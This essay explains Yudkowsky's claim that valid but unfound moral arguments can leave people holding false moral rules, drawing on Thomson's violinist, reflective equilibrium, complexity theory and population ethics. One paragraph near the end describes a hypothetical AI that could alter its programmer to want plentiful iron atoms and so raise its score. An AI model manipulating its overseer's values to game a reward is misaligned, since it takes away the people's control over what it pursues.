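# Unfound moral arguments: how incomplete search can leave people with wrong moral rules

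## The claim and the ideas it needs

An unfound moral argument is one that ought to change someone's moral view but that nobody has yet made, or at least not where that person could hear it. A general moral rule is a moral statement about a whole class of cases, such as "all persons have a right to life". Because some arguments go unfound, a person can hold a false general moral rule even though they could find every fact and inference needed to overturn it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, made this claim in August 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. It draws on older philosophical work about what people would value after full reflection.

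The claim came out of a dispute over metaethics, the study of what moral statements mean and what could make them true. Yudkowsky had been defending the view that "right" refers, roughly, to whatever a person's own moral reasoning would conclude if it were carried to the end. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008). Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. Chappell argued that they plainly disagree, and that any adequate theory of morality has to account for this. But on Yudkowsky's theory, Bob's statement is true if and only if Bob's own moral norms prohibit abortion, while Sally's means only that her norms permit it. They are talking about different things, and both statements can be true, so the theory leaves them with no disagreement. Chappell concluded that it isn't a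 theory of morality.

Philosophers often argue that if two speakers genuinely disagree, they must mean the same thing by the word they are disagreeing over. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) describe this general pattern of argument in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, but they reject it.

Yudkowsky's reply, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), rejected the supposition: "We may not suppose, and there is disputing." He argued that Bob has no direct access to what his morality implies. Yudkowsky guessed that Chappell was picturing Bob's morality as a flat list of the judgements Bob would report, including "abortion is wrong". Yudkowsky pictured it as something closer to a short computer program, and someone can know a program without knowing its output. For example, a Turing machine (a bare formal model of a computer) with six states and two symbols takes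 a few seconds to describe, but one such machine prints about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it stops.

Chappell fairly replied that he had never denied that people can be wrong about their own moral commitments. He had said only that Bob wasn't wrong in the case he was imagining, where Bob's norms really do prohibit abortion and Sally's really do permit it. Yudkowsky answered that this Bob and Sally would be mistaken in thinking they disagreed, since different algorithms would be directing them. Chappell considered that a significant problem, and it is one for the theory of what "wrong" means. It doesn't affect the narrower point, which both men accepted, that Bob can be mistaken about what his own morality implies.

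### Four ways for Bob to be wrong

Yudkowsky sorted Bob's possible mistakes partly by which of Bob's values a correction would change. A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person values for what it brings about. In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), a shopper has pocketed the car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The keys, the car and the drive lose their instrumental value, but the shopper still likes chocolate.

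Moral judgements inherit their force in a similar way, and Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) describes two ways this can happen. An act can be right because of what it leads to, as when pressing a button stops a train before it hits a child. A judgement about a particular case can also follow from a general rule. For example, if it is better for any child to live than to die, it is better for Stephanie to live. Yudkowsky observes that people keep arguing about the general rules even after they reach a terminal value, which is why false rules matter so much to him.

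His list of errors runs as follows.

- Mistaken facts. Bob may believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Correcting him might change his instrumental values, Yudkowsky says, but not his terminal ones.
- False general rules. Bob may have settled what counts as a person while confused about consciousness, and so reached for phrases like "the beginning of life". Clear up the confusion and he will state different rules about which physical things are ends in themselves. His stated terminal values change. Yudkowsky blames such errors on arguments that Bob has never considered, ones "valid but hard to find in the search space", the search space being the set of all arguments that one could build from given premises and rules of inference.
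- Influences that Bob himself would reject. Bob grew up Christian and now thinks that this upbringing shouldn't count. It tilts the scales anyway when he weighs his values for and against abortion, and he takes the result for the output of his considered beliefs.
- Mistaken metaethics. Bob may think that things are right or wrong because God says so, and that the Bible contains God's ban on abortion. He then adds general rules to his beliefs that he would not add if accurate knowledge of the universe had destroyed his theory of morality.

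Yudkowsky doesn't say which values would change if Bob's upbringing and metaethics were corrected, but we can work it out. The upbringing distorts how Bob weighs values that he may well state correctly. Removing its influence changes his verdict on abortion but need not change any general rule, unless he has since based one on that verdict. The metaethical mistake is more serious because it adds whole rules to Bob's list, and if he treats those rules as basic, his stated terminal values are wrong. It is also partly a factual mistake, since it assumes that God exists and issued the prohibition.

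Stated values (Yudkowsky's word was "expressed") are the moral rules and aims that a person would now report. Reflectively endorsed values are those the person would hold after full reflection, if there is a single such set. When Bob drops his old rule about persons, his stated values change. Whether he has acquired a new value or only understood an old one more accurately depends on one's metaethics.

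### A missing fact or a missing argument

Confusion about consciousness is an awkward example of an error that comes from an unfound argument, because it mixes missing facts with missing arguments, and the claim needs to separate them. Yudkowsky imagines Bob becoming "fully informed about consciousness", which sounds like receiving information. Yudkowsky's later essay *By Which It May Be Judged* treats a very similar mistake as factual. In that essay, a person who wrongly thinks that someone called Zaire has no subjective experiences, and so doesn't matter morally, has a mistaken model of the physical world, which is a different error from drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. The original example still partly works, since Bob could know everything about fetal brains and still need an argument to conclude that "the human kind" was the wrong place to draw the line.

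Readers at the time confused them too. In the thread where Chappell had posted his objection, Larry D'Anna commented that the abortion debate was purely a factual dispute about what souls are made of, not a moral one. Chappell answered that D'Anna clearly didn't know the strongest arguments against abortion. D'Anna then read one and still thought it quite wrong, but conceded that the error was "one of moral reasoning and not merely factual".

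The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson had published a cleaner case in 1971. Suppose Bob reasons that every fetus is a person, that every person has a right to life, and that abortion is therefore wrong. Thomson granted both premises for the sake of argument, then described a scenario in which you wake up in bed beside an unconscious violinist with a fatal kidney disease. A society of music lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulation into yours, because only your blood type matches. He will recover if you stay plugged in for nine months, but he will die if you unplug yourself before then. The violinist is a person with a right to life, yet Thomson expected her readers to judge that they may unplug themselves.

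If that judgement is right, Bob's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, which is how Boonin (1997) states Thomson's thesis. Bob also needs a rule something like "whoever has a right to life has a right to whatever they need to stay alive", and the violinist case is a counterexample to it. On this argument, a woman who carries a pregnancy to term seems more like a Good Samaritan, who makes a sacrifice to give another person something they need but have no right to.

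Bob learns nothing about embryology or consciousness from any of this. He already had the idea of a right, and he could have judged the kidnapping case at any time if someone had described it to him. Edmonds (2024), in *Thought experiment 2*, points to the habits of the profession to explain why nobody did so sooner. English-speaking moral philosophers had largely ignored practical questions since the Second World War and worked on the meaning of words like "right" and "wrong", until the Vietnam War, the civil rights movement, feminism and other upheavals made that hard to continue. This may explain a delay of a few decades, but it doesn't explain why nobody described the case in the centuries before.

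Thomson's argument is disputed. One well-known objection is that a pregnant woman, unlike the kidnap victim, usually did something that led to the fetus depending on her. Boonin wrote to answer this objection. If it holds anyway, Sally may be the one who has accepted a false rule because she never met the right argument. It's also possible that neither of them is wrong. Gert (2010), in *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*, holds that most moral questions have a unique correct answer but some do not, and warns against assuming that every controversy can be resolved. The violinist still illustrates how an argument can overturn a rule without any new fact, and readers don't have to take a side on abortion to see this.

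### What "valid" has to mean

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Bob's original argument is not valid. Adding the rule about what people need to stay alive makes it valid, but Thomson's case gives a reason to think the expanded argument is unsound.

Thomson's own argument is harder to fit into these categories. It relies on a judgement about a strange case and on the claim that pregnancy resembles that case in the morally relevant ways. Bob could reply that he must have misjudged the violinist case, and keep his rule. He can't consistently keep both the judgement and the rule, but logic alone doesn't settle which he should give up.

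When Yudkowsky calls an unfound moral argument "valid", he needs a wider sense of the word than the logician's. Here, a legitimate argument is one that ought to change a person's moral view, as opposed to one that merely does. Flattery, exhaustion, or a childhood they have since disowned can also change people's minds, but an argument that worked only in that way would not show that the rule it displaced was wrong. In the story of Bob's upbringing, the standard is which considerations Bob himself does and doesn't accept as morally relevant. Legitimacy therefore depends on the person, at least at first, though many philosophers would want a standard that Bob could get wrong.

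### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers already had an account of how rules, judgements and arguments should correct one another. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, trace it to Nelson Goodman's work on logic in the 1950s. Goodman held that we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person is in reflective equilibrium when their moral principles, particular judgements and background beliefs fit together after this mutual adjustment. Kauppinen and Hirvelä's definition also requires the person to know that they fit.

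Their worked example is an invented character, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She starts out believing that hard work deserves a reward. She also believes that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with anybody deserving anything. She sets aside her conviction that the American economic system is unjust, because she suspects that it comes from envy or from not understanding the system. Yudkowsky's Bob would do the same with his upbringing if he noticed its influence. Then she meets an argument that people can be entitled to what they have without deserving it. This resolves much of the conflict between her beliefs, and she now says that hard work *entitles* people to a reward. The argument changed one of her general convictions without any new fact about the economy.

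Moral generalisation means forming a general rule from particular judgements. Oona's case shows how provisional its results are. Had she never met the argument about entitlement, she might have given up rewards for hard work altogether and ended with beliefs that fitted together just as well. Rawls called an equilibrium "wide" when it results from considering all plausible moral conceptions and the grounds for them, which nobody has done. Even someone whose beliefs fit together perfectly may therefore have to revise them after finding one new argument, and may be unable to tell this from the beliefs themselves.

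### What would make Bob's rule false

Most people in this debate accept that Bob could be wrong because of an argument he hasn't met, but they disagree about what it means for him to be wrong. Moral realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes it, is the view that there are moral truths independent of human practices and of what anyone thinks or would think. Subjectivism is the view that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, either as they are or as they would be after idealisation, an imagined improvement in knowledge, reasoning or self-control. A subjectivist who considers only actual attitudes can hardly account for Bob's error, so the relevant subjectivists here are those who idealise.

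There are four competing explanations of the error. On Yudkowsky's view, a person's present values approximate what their moral reasoning would yield after considering all the arguments, so an unfound argument is a part of that reasoning that nobody has carried out. On a second view, Bob should value what he would want if he were fully informed, and an unfound argument is part of the information he lacks. For the realist, an unfound argument is undiscovered evidence about a moral truth that held all along. On the fourth view, hearing all the arguments would not settle what Bob values. As Chappell suggested in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (2008), different corrections might lead Bob to different conclusions, each of which he would then refuse to give up.

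## How a valid argument can exist and stay unfound

On each of these four views, Bob can accept every premise of an argument and still be unaware of its conclusion. People are often in this position, but the standard logical models of knowledge don't allow for it.

Those models go back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's work in the early 1960s. They represent a person's knowledge as a set of possible worlds, which are all the ways things could be that fit with what the person knows. The person knows a statement if it is true in every world in the set. Suppose Bob knows two premises, and a conclusion follows from them. Both premises are true in every world in his set, so the conclusion is too, since "follows" means that it is true in every world where the premises are true. Therefore, in the model, Bob knows the conclusion. Models of belief work the same way, except that the beliefs may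 be false.

The same goes for everything else that follows from what Bob knows, however long the proof. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person who learned the rules of chess would know at once whether White can force a win.

No finite reasoner can draw every conclusion that follows from their premises, because any set of premises has infinitely many consequences and a person has time for only finitely many thoughts. Most of those consequences are trivial, but finding the others is still hard. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can tell in every case whether a conclusion follows from given premises in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". The simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not" does have such a procedure, which lists every way the basic statements could be true or false and checks that the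 conclusion is true whenever the premises are. But with 30 basic statements, that list has more than a billion rows.

People must sometimes miss even the immediate consequences of their beliefs. A long proof is a chain of short steps, so someone who always saw the immediate consequences would, by repetition, see the remote ones too, and real people often don't. One way to miss an easy step is never to have the relevant premises in mind at the same time.

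In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. Giovanni also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit, even though the same money, given to charity, would save a child far away. And he thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These three beliefs can't all be true, which takes only a few seconds to see. But Giovanni could still hold them for years if he thinks about drowning children and expensive suits on separate occasions, and hardly ever about moral relevance. Carlsmith adds that if Giovanni had to give up one of the three, it would be the belief that the cases don't differ.

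### Finding and checking

Anyone can check that Giovanni's three beliefs conflict once they are written down together. Finding those three among everything he believes is a different task, and computer scientists have a well-developed theory of how much harder finding something can be than checking it.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow illustrates the difference between checking an answer and finding one in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. Suppose your boss at Meta asks you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. If somebody hands you a list of 300 names, you can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. To find such a group, you could try every group of 300, but even among 1,000 users there are more than 10^260 groups to try. Nobody knows a method that is significantly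 faster.

Theorists call a problem efficiently solvable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve efficiently. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same, a question known as the P versus NP problem. Fortnow believes that they differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

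Computational complexity theory also applies to arguments, at least those written in a formal language. Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P equalled NP, one could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. If P and NP differ, no method can do this efficiently in every case.

Moral arguments could go unfound whether or not P equals NP, so the claim that they do should not rest on that question. The theory concerns the hardest cases and how quickly they get harder as they grow. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ while existing programs work well on the problems people care about. Thomson's violinist argument is short, and nothing suggests that it was hard to find in the technical sense. Even if P equals NP, an efficient search method would find nothing until somebody ran it.

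A moral argument also takes more work to check than a formal proof, because the reader has to decide whether the premises are true as well as whether the conclusion follows. Checking that the conclusion follows can itself take an expert many hours when the argument is long, as Fortnow recalls from graduate school in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026).

Computer science offers a recent example of an argument that had gone unfound. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every method for solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it.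 In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that others had already posted follow-up proofs that aimed at simplicity.

The refutation followed from mathematical axioms that everyone in the field had accepted in 1999, and it needed no experiment or new fact about the world. For 27 years, specialists had been assuming something they already had the premises to disprove. This is very close to the position Yudkowsky ascribes to Bob, except that a mathematical proof settles the matter, while a moral argument often leaves its audience a choice of what to give up. Powerful searches miss things too. Earlier that month OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems, but according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), its AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given.

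### Counting the candidates

The number of premise combinations to check grows quickly as arguments use more premises. Suppose Bob accepts 20 premises, some moral and some factual, and that the arguments worth looking for use at most four of them. There are 20 sets of one premise, 190 of two, 1,140 of three and 4,845 of four, which makes 6,195 sets. If he spent a minute on each, asking whether anything interesting follows, he would need about 103 hours, a few weeks' work that a sufficiently worried person might do.

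But everyone has more than 20 beliefs that bear on morality. With 200 premises, there are 66,018,450 sets, and Bob would need more than 125 years of nonstop work to check them at a minute each. Ten times as many premises give him about ten thousand times as many sets. These counts assume that an argument uses at most four premises. Without that limit, 20 premises would give 1,048,575 sets and 200 would give about 1.6 × 10^60.

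In some ways the count is far too low, because it treats an argument as a single step from premises to conclusion, when the conclusion of one step can serve as a premise for the next. If every pair of statements yielded one new conclusion, Bob's 20 premises would give him 190 conclusions, for a total of 210 statements. Pairing those would bring the total to 21,965, and one more round would take it past 241 million. Most real pairs of statements yield nothing new, so this is an upper limit for that kind of inference, but it shows how a chain of three easy steps can be hard to find.

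The count also includes only premises Bob already has. Before 1971 he could have gone through every set of his beliefs about abortion, rights and killing without finding the violinist argument, because "you may unplug yourself from the violinist" was not among them, though he would have agreed with it if asked. Someone had to invent the case first, and there is no list of all possible cases to search.

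In other ways the count is too high, because nobody checks every set. Most of the 66 million sets combine premises that have nothing to do with one another, such as one about promises, one about fish and two about taxation. Someone testing a particular rule will consider only the sets that include it, which cuts the number from 66,018,450 to 1,313,600. If only 15 of the other 199 premises seem relevant, 576 sets remain, and Bob can check them all in a day. People also use rules of thumb for choosing cases, such as trying very large numbers, swapping the people involved, or asking what the rule implies about animals.

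A heuristic saves time by skipping things, and someone who relies on it won't find what it skips, however long they look. Choosing the 15 relevant premises requires a view about what is relevant, and that view may be part of the error. Few people thinking about pregnancy, for example, would have listed kidney disease. The count does show that a person with a few hundred relevant beliefs can't have examined more than a tiny fraction of the combinations, so years of hard thought about a rule are weak evidence that no argument against it exists. How people actually search is an empirical question that the count doesn't settle.

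### A rule about average welfare

Another of Carlsmith's characters, Cindy, is an average utilitarian. Her rule is that a population is better when its average welfare is higher. Carlsmith says she would switch to maximising total welfare if she learned more about the counterintuitive implications of her view. He doesn't say which implications, but one of them can be worked out with arithmetic alone.

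On the welfare scale used here, zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Lives above zero are worth living, and those far below zero are lives of torment, worse than no life at all.

There is a good case for Cindy's average rule. When two populations are the same size, the one with the higher average also has the higher total, so the average and total rules give the same answer to most everyday policy questions. When the sizes differ, the average rule can seem better. For example, ten people at +100 have half the total welfare of 2,000 people at +1, whose lives are barely worth living, so the total rule ranks the larger population higher. Cindy's rule avoids that conclusion, which many people find absurd.

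If ten people are each at -100, their average is -100. Adding ten more people at -80, with nothing changed for the original ten, lowers total welfare from -1,000 to -1,800 but raises the average to -90. Cindy's rule implies that this change is an improvement, although all it does is create ten tormented people.

If m people at welfare level w join a population of n people with average welfare a, the average changes by m(w - a)/(n + m), which is positive whenever w > a. The newcomers' lives are worse than nothing whenever w < 0. So under the rule, creating tormented lives counts as an improvement whenever a < w < 0, meaning the newcomers are badly off but less so than the existing people are on average.

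Cindy can't run into the problem as long as she thinks about populations whose average is above zero. Adding tormented people to such a population always lowers the average, so her rule counts against it, as she would expect. Each of these tests will seem to confirm the rule. She may even have met the mirror image of the bad case. If ten people live at +100 and ten more join them at +80, the average falls to 90, so her rule counts against adding ten very good lives. She might dismiss that because nobody is harmed when a happy person never exists. She would find the result much harder to dismiss if the signs were reversed.

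To find the case, she has to let the size of the population vary, start with welfare below zero, and make the newcomers slightly less miserable than everyone else. She could do the sum in her head, and she already believes that creating tormented people who benefit nobody makes things worse. But she has to make all three choices together, and using the rule in ordinary situations gives her no reason to make any of them. Until she or someone else finds the case, she will go on believing the rule without violating any standard of reasoning that a finite person could meet.

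Written out, the argument is short.

1. A population is better when its average welfare is higher.
2. The twenty people have higher average welfare than the original ten.
3. Therefore the population of twenty is better.

This argument is valid, and the second line is arithmetic. So if Cindy is sure that the third line is false, she has to give up the first.

Cindy could also accept the third line. Suppose you had to live one of the lives in a population, with an equal chance of each. You would do better to choose the population of twenty, where you can expect -90 instead of -100. Someone who thinks this is the right way to compare populations has a reason to keep the average rule and accept the conclusion. An opponent will reply, perhaps without persuading Cindy, that the thought experiment assumes you will exist, when the complaint was that ten people now exist who would have been better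 off not existing.

Cindy could also restrict her rule to populations of equal size, but then it wouldn't answer questions about creating people. Or she could switch to total welfare, as in Carlsmith's story, but then she would have to say something about the 2,000 people at +1. The argument doesn't settle what she should believe about populations, but it does show that she can't keep both her rule and her judgement about the twenty. Before someone tried the case, she had no way of knowing that she had to choose.

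### What the formal work proves

Two recent works apply the mathematics of computation to moral reasoning, and both bear on this problem, though neither models a search for arguments.

*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) opens with the example of a salad bar. If you rate each ingredient separately and take the ones you like, the time you need is proportional to the number of ingredients. But you may love sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple separately and find them disgusting together. To be certain of finding the best salad, you have to consider all 2^n - 1 combinations of n ingredients. With 30 ingredients, there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one per second. Choosing a course of action poses the same problem when actions interact. Four available actions make 15 possible plans, or 64 if the order matters.

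Stenseke then examines problems from the main families of moral theory: those that judge acts by their outcomes, those that judge them by rules or duties, and those centred on character. He finds that most are intractable, meaning that no efficient method solves them in every case, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He reaches this conclusion mostly by putting moral problems in a form to which known results apply. He assumes that each problem has precise inputs and goals, that P and NP differ, and that only an exact solution will do.

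The demand for exact solutions matters most. Stenseke acknowledges that many problems with intractable exact solutions have efficient approximate ones, but defends the stricter standard partly because it is hard to say how close an approximation must be. That standard may be reasonable for a machine that has to find the best action. But someone looking for an argument against a moral rule doesn't need the best one. One good counterexample is enough, and Cindy could stumble on hers in an afternoon. The salad bar is a closer match for a person who wants to be certain that a rule has *no* counterexamples. That person would have to check every case or find a general proof, and for most moral rules nobody has done either.

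Stenseke published before the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, but these results rest on the weaker assumption that P and NP differ, which can be true even though the hypothesis is false. Stenseke classifies the salad problem as hard using Subset Sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list of n numbers so that they add up to a given target. Fortnow also notes that OpenAI's algorithm brings nothing new for Subset Sum. The best methods for it still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps. And whether or not P and NP differ, if the taste of each combination can be anything at all, you can't safely skip any of them, since the one you skip might be the best.

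The refutation has little practical effect even on 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) ask what a reasoner with limited resources has to leave out. They represent a moral situation as a network in which the nodes are people or other beings that matter and the links show who affects whom. An action sets off a series of changes in the network, and its true value is the total welfare over all future steps, with later steps counting for less. Nobody can follow all of this, so a reasoner simplifies the network and looks only a limited number of steps ahead. *Breadth* is the number of nodes plus links in the simplified network, where one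 node may stand for several people. *Depth* is the number of steps ahead that the reasoner follows. *Moral regret* is the true value of the best possible action minus that of the action the reasoner chooses.

They prove that the resources needed to store a picture grow at least in proportion to its breadth b, and that the resources needed to work out consequences grow at least in proportion to breadth times depth, bH. To get a definite trade-off, they then assume that the total is αb + βbH^p, where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. If this total can't exceed a fixed limit, a reasoner who represents more people separately can't look as far ahead. When p is 1, doubling the breadth cuts the greatest possible depth by at least half.

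The worked example is a small online community with two extremists, two moderates, and a "connector" who links the groups. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or sanction the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads. All the values are negative because the model counts only harms, so the value closest to zero is best.

| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
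|---|---|---|
| 2 | -0.297 | -0.088 |
| 10 | -0.581 | -0.715 |
| No limit | -0.634 | -0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction the connector along with the extremists, because that quickly stops the extremists from influencing the moderates. But by the tenth step, the connector's resentment has spread through the whole network, and sanctioning only the extremists would have been better. Sanctioning both has a regret of about 0.322. A moderator who groups the connector with the extremists makes the same mistake however far ahead they look, because they can't consider sanctioning the extremists without the connector.

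The moderator in this example has exactly the right values and makes no errors of reasoning within the simplified picture. Kanwal and colleagues infer that people who share all their values can still disagree persistently, because they simplify in different ways. They chose the numbers to illustrate this point, so the example shows that such disagreement is possible but not how often it happens.

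It is also a different kind of error from Cindy's. The model assumes that the reasoner already knows what makes a situation better or worse and how each action will play out, and can always find the best action within the simplified picture. The error is in predicting consequences, which makes it closer to Bob's mistakes of fact than to a false general rule. Kanwal and colleagues list learning what contributes to welfare as one source of moral progress, but they set it aside to study how a reasoner should divide a budget between breadth and depth. Cindy's question couldn't come up in their model because the set of beings in the network never changes, and when the size of a population is fixed, average and total welfare always rank the options in the same order.

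## Rightness as the result of moral reasoning nobody has finished

Cindy can't keep both her rule and her judgement about the twenty tormented people, but that conflict doesn't establish what would make the rule false. Yudkowsky answers that her word "right" already stands for something definite, a long process of moral reasoning that she has only begun. Her rule is false if it would be rejected once that reasoning was finished.

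Yudkowsky reached this view in *The Meaning of Right* by replacing the word "right" with what it stands for. The replacement is a very long sentence that begins with whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. It includes the moral arguments "that would sway me if I heard them" as well as the speaker's present values. Cindy's present values therefore approximate the ones she would have after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". He calls this replacement a computation, meaning a definite procedure whose result doesn't depend on anyone carrying it out.

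People use this computation constantly, but they cannot write it out or inspect it, just as they use their neurons without being able to inspect them. Even if they had it written out in full, they would not have enough computing power to search all the arguments that might persuade them, so in practice they have to go on arguing as before.

The computation also includes a standard for what counts as an argument. Yudkowsky imagines someone who says their disgust at interracial marriage is a moral intuition. He replies that there is no general rule to obey intuitions. The person can weigh the disgust against other considerations, such as that a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody, and then reject the intuition. They can only judge it using the rest of their morality.

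### Pebbles and calculators

Yudkowsky agrees with sceptics that physics contains no such property as rightness, but he thinks moral judgements can be true anyway. A creature's brain might automatically sort groups of objects by their remainder after division by five. Seventeen objects would look "two-ish" to it, and so would two objects, though it may not know how to count. If the creature thought two-ishness was a physical property like electric charge, it would be mistaken. Its judgement that the seventeen objects are two-ish would still be true, and "three-ish" would be false.

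Yudkowsky's main example is a rectangle of pebbles. You count 19 along one side and 103 along the other, then go home and work out that there are 1,957. You have learned something new about the pebbles without looking at them again. He thinks moral discovery can work the same way. Someone sees a slave being whipped and thinks nothing of it, then goes home, imagines being the slave, and concludes that slavery is wrong.

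You can also know something about an answer before you have it. Suppose you have counted eight pebbles in a line, with more to go, when somebody blindfolds you and asks how many pebbles six such lines would contain. You can say that the number is even and greater than 48. Bob might similarly be sure that his finished morality would forbid torture for fun, but have no idea whether it would permit abortion.

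The analogy also gives a reason to expect agreement. If two people multiply 19 by 103 in separate rooms, we can predict that their answers will match even if we don't know the answer, because they are working on the same question. Yudkowsky thinks people who reflect separately on a moral question agree more often than they would by chance, though he offers no data. He grants that this resemblance doesn't prove morality is like multiplication.

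Suppose a cosmic ray hits a calculator, which then displays 1,959 when the correct product is 1,957. Every particle in it has obeyed the laws of physics, so nothing in a purely physical description counts as a mistake. The display is wrong only as an answer to the question the user had in mind. No single calculator can serve as the standard, since any of them might be faulty. On this view, Bob's "abortion is wrong" is likewise an error if it differs from the answer to the question he is asking. That answer is already fixed even if nobody has found the argument for it, just as a product is fixed before anyone does the multiplication.

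### Why "right" doesn't mean "whatever I would want"

Suppose someone slips Bob a pill that makes him want to kill people. He now approves of killing, and he might still approve however much he learned. Most people would say the pill hadn't made killing right, and Yudkowsky's theory implies the same.

Taking the pill would replace the computation in Bob's mind today, R, with a different one, K, that would lead him to approve of killing. When Bob says today that killing would be wrong even if he took the pill, he is using R to judge the imagined situation. The pill would change which computation controls Bob's behaviour, but it can't change R itself, just as damaging a calculator can't change the product of 19 and 103.

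In programmers' terms, rightness is a one-place function. Its only input is a situation, whereas a two-place function would take a person and a situation. Two people could still use the word "right" for different functions. Yudkowsky hopes they don't, but that hope depends on a separate claim, that people with intact brains are psychologically very alike.

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) makes the same point with two kinds of calculator. When you press 2, + and 3 on an ordinary calculator, it tries to work out 2 + 3 and can get it wrong. The second kind would work out what it will itself display when you press those keys, so any answer it displayed would be correct, whether 5 or 900. Someone who took "what is right?" to mean "what will I decide?" would be like the second calculator, and could never make a moral mistake.

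Yudkowsky came to this distinction by thinking about how to build an AI that does what its programmer wants. In his example, the AI scores one point for each unit of something the programmer wants weakly and two if the programmer wants it strongly. Twenty units of a weakly wanted thing score 20. But the AI could alter the programmer to strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then thirty units would score 60. Yudkowsky thinks a theory of rightness should agree with the current programmer, who would be horrified by the alteration, even though the altered programmer would be delighted.

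### Ord's paraphrase

Summarizing *The Meaning of Right* in its comments, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Full information included the relevant facts and the best philosophical arguments. For judgements about other people, he added that when Ann judges that Ben should do something, she is judging that she would want him to do it if she were fully informed.

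Ord didn't hold this view himself, but he saw some attractions in it. It allows that people can be mistaken about what they should do and that others can argue them out of the mistake, and it explains "should" in terms of the simpler idea of wanting. He thought one drawback was that Ann could be correct that Ben should do something while Carl was correct that Ben shouldn't. Academic philosophers have developed similar views, known as ideal-advisor theories.

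Yudkowsky rejected the paraphrase. He held that "I should X" means that X answers a very long question that starts with "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" That question is about people's lives and doesn't mention what the speaker would attempt.

He was partly right. Read literally, the paraphrase fails the pill test, because a fully informed Bob who had taken the pill might well try to kill. But we can easily repair it by asking what Bob *as he is now* would want if he were fully informed. The repaired version gives the same verdict on the pill as Yudkowsky, and the remaining disagreement is about why killing is wrong. A perfect calculator would display 1,957, but that isn't why the product is 1,957. In the same way, Yudkowsky can say that killing is wrong because of what happens to the victim, and that a well-informed Bob's aversion to it is only a reliable sign that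 it is wrong.

This defence is harder to maintain for arguments Bob hasn't heard. An argument belongs to Bob's computation because it would sway him. If the violinist case would sway Bob but not Sally, it belongs to his computation and not to hers, solely because of how they would react. So Yudkowsky removed Bob's wants from the meaning of "right" and then reintroduced something very like them. He could reply that Bob's reactions only identify which computation is his, and that the computation itself is about other things. That position is consistent, but he then needs another way to describe the parts of the computation that nobody has reached.

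Commenters ran into the same difficulty four years later under Wei Dai's *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. One commenter defined a made-up word, "foobar", as whatever you would say about foobar after hearing every argument about it. If that is the whole definition, you can say anything and be right, so there is no point in reasoning about it. Another replied with the example of Alice, who already uses "foobar" to mean the set {1, 2, 3}. Working out what she would say leads to the right answer, but "what Alice would say" isn't a correct definition of foobar, because foobar would still be {1, 2, 3} if she said {4, 5, 6}. The first commenter then asked for a correct definition of "morality", and the second doubted they could give a short, direct one.

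### A request for one precise sentence

Ord wanted a statement of the theory that other people could apply without consulting Yudkowsky. He asked for an introductory paragraph, then an "if and only if" sentence connecting a person's judgement about what someone should do with ordinary facts about the world, then a paragraph or two to clear up ambiguities. Yudkowsky wasn't sure what Ord was asking for and said he distrusted ideas dressed up as mathematics, so Ord explained that he meant careful English.

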